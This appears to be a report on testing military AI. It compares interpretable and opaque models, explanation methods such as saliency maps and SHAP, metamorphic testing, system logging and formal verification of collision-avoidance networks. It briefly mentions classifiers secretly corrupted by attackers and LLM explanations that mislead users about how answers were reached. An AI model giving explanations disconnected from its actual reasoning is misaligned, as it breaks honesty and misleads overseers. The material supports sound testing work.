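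This design is weak because each curve ignores the other features. Suppose a valve is faulty whenever its position disagrees with the command it received. The two faulty cases are "told to open, but closed" and "told to close, but open". The two healthy cases pair the same commands and positions the other way, so the scores of the faulty pair and the healthy pair always have the same sum. No choice of curves can therefore score both faulty cases above both healthy ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose performance when complex interactions between features dominate the data, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. An engineer who understands the valve can fix the problem by adding a column that records whether command and position agree. Rudin's argument relies on this sort of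 data preparation.

Larger comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. Interpretable models can still do worse on individual datasets, sometimes by a large margin. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tabular data, which it classes as fully interpretable, and compares it with simpler interpretable models and three black boxes. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The dataset codes are those used in the paper.

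| Dataset | Best black box | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

With the simple models, the loss ranges from 0.015 to 0.190. The new network nearly eliminates the largest loss, on GE, but is still 0.064 behind on CO. The standard deviations reach 0.032, so the smallest gaps mean little. The designers were also testing their own network, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that this can bias a comparison in the new method's favour.

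Billa and colleagues, who were not proposing a new model, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of the datasets and a category in the other 79. For numbers, additive models called explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually performed best. For categories, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not help to predict which would be. A programme that needs a readable classifier should therefore expect to try several methods. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train. The study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it does not measure how they perform against black boxes.

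The models that currently perform best on tabular data are hard to interpret. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Combinations of many different models performed best overall, and large pretrained models dominated on small datasets. The researchers ranked the models by Elo rating, which reflects how often one model beats another but not by how much. A model that won every comparison by 0.1 points would get a very high rating. The ranking is therefore compatible with the small gaps that Kruschel and colleagues describe, and a buyer would need the underlying scores to judge whether the winner's lead matters.

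### Images and raw sensor data

A rule about a single pixel is useless, because the same pixel may show a tank in one frame and grass in the next. Interpretable image models therefore need an intermediate step that turns pixels into something people can name or recognise.

Prototype networks classify images by comparing them with stored examples. During training, the network stores parts of images, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. To label a new image, it compares parts of that image with the stored ones and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box models from which they were derived. If a network matches a haystack to a stored picture of a turret, a tester can see that match, although the measure of similarity is learned and may be hard to understand.

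A concept bottleneck model uses named properties. One network, g, looks at the image x and estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen. A second model, f, sees only those estimates and picks the label, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). For the reconnaissance drone, the concepts could be tracks, a turret, a long gun barrel and a row of windows. In an invented design, f adds up

2 × tracks + 2 × turret + 2 × barrel − 4 × windows − 3

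and turns the total t into a probability of "tank" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

| Image | Tracks | Turret | Barrel | Windows | Total | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on a road | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 2.32 | 91% |
| Bus | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −6.40 | 0.2% |
| Tank in deep snow | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.68 | 34% |

A tester can see that the drone missed the tank in the snow because g found the turret but not the tracks or the barrel. If the tester sets those two concepts to 1 by hand, the total rises to 2.72 and the probability to 94 per cent. The fault therefore lies in g, and testers should use the next flights to check how well g detects tracks and barrels in snow. Testers can also check f completely, since four yes-or-no concepts have only 16 combinations. But g is still a neural network with all the testing problems of one, and someone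 has to label every concept in every training image, which means 40,000 labels for 10,000 images with four concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which set out the modern form of the design, describes several ways to train the two parts. Developers can train them separately, or train them together to minimise

error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

When λ is close to zero, training puts almost no weight on the concepts, so the result is effectively an ordinary network. On knee X-rays and photographs of birds, the bottleneck models had errors comparable to those of standard networks. But the standard network misidentified 17.5 per cent of the birds, so the similar result on birds is little evidence of how the models would compare on a task that allows only one error in 100.

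However, the later *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states that the bottleneck often reduces accuracy. Some designers recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel that lets information bypass the concepts, but then part of each answer depends on information people can't read. With a side channel, the drone's model might learn to detect churned mud while its concept list still showed a turret and tracks.

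The concept estimates may also carry hidden information. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that a standard bottleneck model became substantially less accurate at identifying birds when researchers rounded its concept estimates to yes or no. Some of the drop may be due to the loss of legitimate uncertainty, but f may also have been using small differences, such as that between 0.81 and 0.84, as a signal about something other than the concept.

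The explanation is only as accurate as the concept estimates. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models identified concepts in pictures of playing cards with about 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the best figure on chest X-rays was about 75 per cent. If a model identified each of the drone's four concepts with 75 per cent accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in only 32 per cent of images.

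Two studies suggest that the loss of accuracy is shrinking. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), 50 concepts gave reasonable accuracy on three sets of images, and accuracy stopped improving much at around 300. Rudin estimates that people can handle five to nine things at a time, so a tester can hardly follow 300 concepts at once. *AnyBottle* (2026) needed far fewer concepts than earlier methods. It trains a bottleneck model to imitate an opaque "teacher" network and adds concepts where accuracy requires them. Across six datasets, it matched its teacher on most, beat it on one set of flower photographs, and came within two points on a set of dogs and a set of skin lesions. It uses no hand-made concept labels, so someone still has to check that each concept means what its name suggests.

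*AnyBottle* is the best evidence so far that interpretable image models can perform nearly as well as opaque ones. It partly supports *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that restates Rudin's position and boldly claims that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer-vision benchmarks. But a two-point gap would be serious for a weapon, and a bottleneck that depends on an opaque network to find its concepts is only partly interpretable.

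### Networks with sparse weights

OpenAI has tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. A network's weights are numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another, and in an ordinary, "dense" network nearly all of them are nonzero. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each artificial neuron had just a few connections to trace.

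To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, which they call a circuit, that could still do the task while everything else was held at its average value. They then averaged the number of connections in these circuits across the tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall error in predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on its task collapsed, which is good evidence that they had found the right part.

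Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. If the drone's recogniser needed the same increase, an image that it now processes in ten milliseconds would take between one and ten seconds.

With the total size of the network fixed, removing more weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. DARPA had described this trade-off, and the researchers measured it. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both capability and interpretability. A larger network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. The researchers could not yet keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones, but hope to build readable models up to the level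 of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

Small circuits can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined weights one at a time and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones had a meaning people could state, far more than in dense models. It also used small models.

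### Which military tasks resemble the evidence?

DARPA chose two problems for its programme: finding events of interest in large collections of images and other media, and controlling autonomous vehicles on simulated missions. Rudin's main examples come from courts, credit scoring, medicine and the power grid, where the data is mostly in tables. DARPA and Rudin could therefore both be right about the problems they considered.

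Many military tasks use tabular data, as Rudin's do. Maintenance staff predict gearbox failures from vibration, temperature and flying hours. Air-defence software sorts aircraft by speed, altitude and transponder reply, and electronic-warfare staff sort radar pulses by frequency, width and spacing. The tabular studies give a programme good reason to try an interpretable model first for these tasks. They offer less guidance about an enemy who changes his behaviour. Erickson and colleagues left out data that shifts over time. Billa and colleagues tested their methods on shifted data but did not compare them with black-box models.

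The tank recogniser, a sonar classifier and a radar-image analyser all do tasks similar to those in the image studies. Birds and flowers photographed at close range are easier to recognise than a camouflaged vehicle a few dozen pixels long, so concept accuracy for tanks may be closer to that for chest X-rays than to that for playing cards. None of these comparisons measures an accuracy gap for reinforcement learning. The sparse transformers are closest to a command tool that processes text, but they are far too small to do that job.

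A programme can measure the performance gap on its own data with fairly little effort. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones, and choosing something more complex only if the gain is significant and relevant. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Designers can also combine a black box with an interpretable model. In the drone, a network could estimate a vehicle's length, height and temperature, and a short rule list could use those estimates to decide whether to send the vehicle's coordinates to the artillery. Testers could then check the decision rules exhaustively and reserve test flights for checking the network's estimates.

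### Do readable models help testers find faults?

The best demonstration comes from OpenAI's sparse transformers. One task was to decide whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. By reading the circuit, the researchers learned that the model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text grows (two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 symbols but 0.02 in 100), so the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. Both this model and dense models of similar ability made that error. The researchers also got the model to predict two brackets for a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Random testing on short lists would have missed both faults.

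Rudin describes another real case, in which her team found errors in the New York grid's data by reading the team's models. But there was no comparison group, and in both cases the people reading the models had built them. Government testers usually have less time and know the model less well. Rudin also claims that an interpretable model would have exposed a medical network's reliance on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images. The researchers who built that network found the fault even though the network was opaque.

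DARPA's programme collected much more evidence about people, in studies with about 12,700 participants, but it mostly concerned explanations and their users. According to Turek, people preferred systems that gave explanations, and explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. In work closer to testing, a person using one of the programme's tools was better than the automated systems of 2020 at detecting classifiers that an attacker had secretly corrupted. Those classifiers were opaque, so the advantage came from the tool rather than from an interpretable model.

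In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office published a synopsis of the programme. The synopsis, *XAI* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2022), warns that systems unable to explain their decisions to users will be less effective. None of these studies measured whether readable models are easier to test. To measure this, researchers could plant the same faults in a readable model and an opaque one of equal accuracy, give two groups of testers the same number of hours and flights, and count the faults each group finds.

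## What can testers learn from a model they cannot read?

Where readable models perform worse, or none exists for the task, a programme will probably use an opaque network. Testers can still change its inputs, watch its outputs and record what happens in the system around it. The Department of Defense considers this important because tests usually cover few of the possible inputs, so a model can do well by "getting lucky". More trials on the same muddy range would not help, since a network that had learned to detect mud instead of tanks would pass 299 of them as easily as 30. Testers therefore need evidence that the model's answers depend on the features it is meant to detect.

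### Measuring the influence of each input

The simplest method is the drop-column test. Suppose a model predicts gearbox failures from 20 columns of data. Engineers delete the oil-temperature column, retrain the model and see how much its predictions change, either for one gearbox or on average. Testing every column this way means retraining the model 20 times. The test can mislead when two columns carry similar information. Without oil temperature, the retrained model may use casing temperature instead and give nearly the same predictions, even if the original model relied heavily on oil temperature. A permutation test keeps the column but fills it with values picked at random from other cases, which makes the column useless to the model.

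Engineers use saliency maps for images because deleting a single pixel from every photograph would reveal very little. For each pixel, a computer calculates the partial derivative of the network's score, which is how steeply the score rises or falls as that pixel changes slightly. Pixels with the steepest slopes appear brightest on the map. But a slope describes only tiny changes. If the network's score for "tank" is already near its maximum, changing one turret pixel may barely affect the score, although hiding the whole turret would halve it. A method called Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

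Shapley values measure what each input contributes in combination with the others. In the department's version, engineers train a separate model on every combination of inputs and average the change in the prediction when they add a given input. With 20 inputs, that means about a million models (2^20). Popular tools such as SHAP approximate the result with one trained model, replacing the "missing" inputs with neutral values.

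In an invented example, a drone's image recogniser gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "tank". A tester uses grey patches to cover the turret, then the churned ground, then both, and runs the recogniser on each version.

| Turret | Ground | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 |
| visible | hidden | 0.50 |
| hidden | visible | 0.80 |
| visible | visible | 0.90 |

Uncovering the turret adds 0.40 if the ground is hidden and 0.10 if the ground is visible, so the turret's Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Uncovering the ground adds 0.70 if the turret is hidden and 0.40 if the turret is visible, which averages 0.55. The two values add to 0.80, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the table. The recogniser labelled the photograph correctly, but the ground contributed more than twice as much as the turret.

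Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, start from many altered copies of one input. LIME runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear equation to the scores. For the four versions above, weighted equally, the best fit is

score ≈ 0.175 + 0.25 × turret + 0.55 × ground

where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. The slopes match the Shapley values here, though in larger problems they generally differ. The equation misses all four scores by 0.075, because the turret matters less once the ground is visible and a straight line cannot represent that. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, which is useful to government testers if a vendor will not release the network. The department notes that it works best on continuous scores. If a brittle network's score jumps between nearly identical images, a straight line may describe it badly.

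### Do the explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually does. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until they had erased everything it had learned. A faithful saliency map should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network.

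In a second check, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some maps still traced the handwritten digits in the test images plausibly. A map that neatly outlines a tank is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tank to classify the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. A test team should therefore run the checks on its own network and data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects in a frame, which the drone's recogniser must also do.

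Many researchers now delete pixels in order of their supposed importance and watch how fast the network's confidence falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this on 200 images of hands. Average confidence during deletion was 0.081 in the order given by Grad-CAM's maps and 0.211 in random order. This is a modest result, since a map that simply outlined every hand might also beat random order. But the maps collapsed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers, so they depended on what it had learned. The maps were also coarse. Each cell covered 16 × 16 pixels, so a tank 32 pixels long would span two cells, too few to separate its turret from its tracks or the surrounding mud.

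Deletion scores depend on how large the deleted patches are, what replaces them and which label's confidence the researchers measure, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). If the network in the worked example never saw a grey rectangle in training, its score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the turret is gone. The same paper cites an experiment by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the supposedly important pixels, retrained the networks and found that several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. It also cites researchers who changed the maps by altering images imperceptibly, which matters if an enemy can influence what the camera sees.

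*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that faithfulness also has several definitions, which are not equivalent. One measures how far the score drops when the top-ranked feature is removed, which is 0.40 for the churned ground. Another measures the drop when only that feature remains, which is 0.10. A third checks whether the contributions add up to the change in the score. Shapley values always pass this check because their formula guarantees it, so a vendor who shows that they add up perfectly has given very little evidence of faithfulness.

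Recent results for SHAP are weak. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores' correlation with the features' real importance was 0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions of the experiment. SHAP also did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. These were internal features of a language model, so the results may not carry over to a vision network or a table of gearbox data.

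### Can they expose an unknown shortcut?

Even a faithful explanation may not help testers who do not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building networks with known faults. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the same feature to other images switched its prediction to that class for more than 85 per cent of them.

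The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts, and a control group saw predictions without explanations. Without the warning, nobody could use any of the three explanation methods effectively to detect a shortcut. With it, only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. This method measures how far a network's answers depend on a property someone has named. In separate computer tests, saliency maps also raised false alarms, indicating shortcuts in networks that did not use them.

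*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common score for comparing them. Even when explanations score well, a tester looking at them might not notice the shortcut.

Documentation can give testers the warning that some participants lacked. The department expects a data card to let testers trace features of the training data to the model's outputs, and a model card to let them trace performance from the requirements onwards. If the drone's data card shows that every tank photograph came from one range after rain, testers know to suspect that the model is relying on mud. But developers write the cards and can list only the faults they have noticed, so testers should also look through a sample of the training images.

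Combining many maps may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful regions and tabulates how much influence each kind of region has across a dataset. Its tables revealed shortcuts that barely affected accuracy and that standard tests could have missed. For the drone, such a table could show that ground accounts for half the influence on "tank" labels, which a tester might not notice by looking at maps one at a time. It would be less useful for a shortcut with no region of its own, such as a camera fault that affects the whole frame.

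### Do explanations help people predict a model or catch its errors?

The clearest recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated AI so that the researchers could control exactly how correct each explanation was. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted section and asked which of two classes the AI would choose. A planted peak meant one class and a planted valley the other. Random bumps of similar size hid the peak or valley, so participants needed the highlighting to find it. They had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

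| Overlap between highlighting and true feature | Correct predictions (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive. At 70 per cent overlap or below, no participant predicted more than three-quarters of the answers correctly. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 people could describe the rule afterwards. Trained testers would have far longer than the 12 minutes participants typically spent, and might do better. But real saliency maps are seldom known to be even 85 per cent correct. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlighting was perfect, so asking operators whether an explanation is useful is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it.

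Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included a placebo explanation and found that real ones gave people little benefit and sometimes led to worse decisions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found, in experiments with 1,150 people, that the usefulness of individual methods varied widely among three real-world scenarios.

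People may do better with a model they can read. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened an additive model of bicycle rentals by training it on less data, so that it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. After studying the model's curves and receiving feedback on practice cases, 42 participants made predictions with an average error of 99 rentals, against the model's 121. They identified its weak regions 33 per cent of the time, about twice the 17 per cent expected by chance. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed page of guidance. Because everyone saw the curves, the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of feedback and common sense about cycling. Participants were also still wrong about the weak regions two-thirds of the time,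 even though cycling is far more familiar than radar or sonar.

Explanations can also make errors harder to catch. DARPA's programme reported that explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong, but persuasive text from language models may have the opposite effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations people rated most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer were produced independently of that process. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps were the hardest flaws to spot in a chain of reasoning, and that people who overlooked a flaw kept trusting the model.

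A programme that relies on explanations to keep operators alert should test operators with and without the explanations, and include many cases in which the model is wrong.

### Testing without an answer key

Testers can use saliency maps and data cards to identify possible faults in a model, then check for them by changing the suspected feature directly. These checks often do not need labelled data. Ordinary software tests rely on an oracle, a specification of the correct output for each input, whereas metamorphic testing uses a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes. According to the Department of Defense, the rule can require the output to stay the same or to change in a known way.

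If testers rotate an overhead photograph of a tank by 90 degrees, the label should stay the same. Suppose they rotate 1,000 unlabelled frames, each showing one vehicle, and the recogniser changes its answer on 40. Each of those 40 pairs contains at least one error, because the vehicle cannot be both a tank and something else. Testers therefore know, without labelling any frames, that at least 40 of the 2,000 answers, or 2 per cent, are wrong. They can also check the vehicle's reported position, which should rotate with the image. If the recogniser places a tank 100 pixels above the centre of the frame, it should place it 100 pixels to the right of centre after a clockwise quarter-turn.

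A network can give consistent answers that are wrong. One that labels every image a tank passes the rotation test, and one that detects mud instead of tanks may pass too, since the mud turns with the picture. To check whether a network relies on the mud, testers can cut the tank out of the image and paste it onto asphalt, where the label should stay the same, or erase the tank and leave the mud, where the label should change. Because a brittle network might react to traces of the editing, testers can also paste the tank back onto similar mud as a control. If the label changes there too, the editing may be the cause.

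The rule also has to suit the mission. An overhead camera may see a tank from any direction, but a camera pointing at the horizon will rarely see one upside down, so failures on upside-down images matter less there. Rotated copies of one frame are not independent trials, so testers cannot count them separately in the zero-failure formula.

### Recording what happens inside the system

Even a perfect explanation of the recogniser is little use if the fault lies elsewhere in the drone. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues divide a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and selection of an action. They argue that testers need instruments at each stage, because they cannot tell from mission results alone where a decision went wrong.

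In their example, a radar alerts an operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing one type. The radar may not detect it, or the software may misclassify it, decide that no alert is needed or give an ineffective alert. The operator may also overlook a good alert. The mission fails in the same way in every case, but each fault needs a different repair.

An invented log from the drone shows how this works when the drone flies over a tank and reports nothing:

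| Stage | What the log records | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | tank, score 0.93 | tank |
| Reasoning | 40 m outside the patrol area | 20 m inside it |
| Selection | no report | should have reported |

Retraining the recogniser would waste money here, because the drone recognised the tank and misjudged its position.

Diagnosis can also show whether a fault is worth trying to repair. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a Doppler radar should easily separate fast-moving vehicles from the background, so a failure there suggests a faulty implementation that engineers can fix. With slow vehicles, a higher detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more targets, so commanders have to choose which error to reduce. Some stationary vehicles may be indistinguishable from their surroundings with any sensor the platform can carry. For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts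 which of these situations applies.

Reading the records takes work because a machine's internal picture of the world may look nothing like a person's, and testers need to know what a correct one would contain. That picture can also be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle that measures wheel grip but not temperature may brake badly on ice even if all its data are correct. Some AI designs also do not clearly separate perception, reasoning and selection.

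The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes "cognitive instrumentation", in which tools built into the system record sensor readings, its internal representation of its surroundings and the path to each decision, both in trials and in operation. Testers also deliberately vary conditions and watch the effects. The aim is to tell coding errors from inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. The department says the method is emerging and lacks resources. A complete record of a network's internal numbers is no easier to read than the network itself, and the department warns that AI components may still need explanation tools.

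Testers can experiment with the records through a test user interface, a set of controls and displays that lets them create scenarios, alter sensor readings, inject software faults and stop the system in an emergency. To investigate the unreported tank, a tester could replay the flight with the correct position. If the drone then reported the tank, that would support the diagnosis. The department cautions that these interfaces can be expensive and complex, and that injected faults may not capture real conditions.

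### The cost of recording, and the case for keeping it

Recording equipment takes up space, adds weight, and needs power, cooling and processing time. If a small drone draws 200 watts and can fly for 30 minutes, a recorder that draws another 10 watts would shorten the flight by almost a minute and a half, before counting its weight.

The storage and radio bandwidth a system needs depend mainly on what its designers choose to record. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes a second, or 672 gigabytes an hour. Sending an hour of it over a 10-megabit link would take about six days. A log of the recogniser's outputs, at one kilobyte a frame, takes 108 megabytes an hour. Compressing the video saves most of the space, but it alters the pixels, and a brittle network may produce a different output when testers replay the compressed frames.

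Designers can save space by continuously overwriting a buffer that holds the last 30 seconds of raw video, about 5.6 gigabytes, and preserving it whenever something goes wrong. However, if the drone fails to detect a tank, nothing triggers the save. Also saving one raw frame every ten seconds adds about 2.2 gigabytes an hour and gives testers a sample to check for missed tanks.

The Department of Defense argues for keeping diagnostic equipment in AI-enabled systems after fielding, because engineers need it to correct a model that deteriorates after retraining. It compares the equipment to the data ports in cars and the flight recorders in airliners, for which designers already allow space, power and weight. It also notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for feedback from the field on rare and unforeseen events, which would be hard to diagnose without a record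 of the system's state at the time.

The guidebook's account of two failures of self-driving cars operated by Cruise shows how much such a record may need to cover. One car dragged a pedestrian and another hit an articulated bus. Analysts found problems in oversight, design, maintenance and testing, including outdated road maps that showed the wrong number of lanes. Investigators could not have identified those maps as outdated from a log of camera images and network outputs alone. The recorder also needs to store the versions of the model, software and maps in use, so that they can be matched to the model and data cards.

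Removing the logging equipment can create more work for testers. Logging uses processor time, so a drone without it may respond at slightly different speeds from the one that passed the trials, and testers would have to check its timing again. Keeping the equipment carries a security risk, since an enemy who captures a drone might learn from its records which vehicles the recogniser misses. Designers can encrypt the records, which takes more processing, or store fewer of them, which leaves testers with less evidence. Government testers will benefit from the records only if the contract gives them access.

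## Can a neural network be designed so that its behaviour can be proved?

Logs and explanation methods help testers understand what a network did with inputs it has already met. For some networks, engineers can also prove what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. A formal proof covers a region of inputs, X, and a set of permitted outputs, Y. It establishes that, for a network f,

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

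A trial checks a single input x, and a series of trials without failures supports only a statistical claim about untested inputs. A proof covers every input in X, so it rules out failures between test points there, though the network may still be brittle outside X. The Department of Defense presents formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, as a complement to physical testing. Whether a programme can use them depends largely on the network's size, its number of inputs and how developers train it.

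### A proof with two neurons

Suppose an invented network corrects a drone's heading. Its input x is the heading error, from −10 to 10 degrees, and its output y is the size of the turn it commands, in degrees per second. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂

Each neuron applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a widely used activation function that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers want to prove that the network never commands a turn faster than 3 degrees per second.

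The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the range of the input through the network. If x lies between −10 and 10, each neuron lies between 0 and 10, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 3, the proof fails, although the network never actually commands more than 2. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to equal 10 at once, which would require x to be 10 and −10 at the same time. Splitting the range in two solves the problem:

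| Heading error | h₁ | h₂ | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| −10 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |

The last two rows cover every possible error, so the turn rate never exceeds 2 degrees per second. Verification programs combine bounds and splits in much the same way, usually with tighter bounds. They search for an input that violates the property. If they find one, engineers can replay it as a counterexample. If they rule out every possible input, the property holds. If they run out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

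### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that its developers had focused on a lookup table that turned sensor measurements into advice for the aircraft. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which raised concerns about running it on certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained a neural network to replace the table, then split that network into 45 smaller ones to get answers faster. Together, the 45 take up less than 3 megabytes.

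Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Replacing the table with neural networks saved memory but made the system harder to check. A computer can go through a finite table entry by entry, but a network also responds to all the values between the entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network. They wrote a verification program, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties. Some applied to one network and others to dozens,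 making 171 checks in all.

| Situation and required behaviour | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
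| Four properties that each require one advisory in one region | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The violation in the row about "weak left" exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Some of the proofs were slow. The 41 proofs in the top row took a total of about 110 hours, and one of the four single-region proofs took 50 hours. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic to save time, so Katz and colleagues do not claim its results are absolutely guaranteed.

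Nine years later, these networks are an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs answered every question in the ACAS Xu set within the limit of 116 seconds each. The set has grown to 186 questions because the organisers apply four of the properties to all 45 networks, including some that the 2017 study left out. Even if every question took the full time, one computer would finish in six hours. A development programme that retrained such networks could therefore repeat all the proofs overnight, whereas repeating flight trials would cost nearly as much as running them the first time.

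### Why some networks are harder to prove

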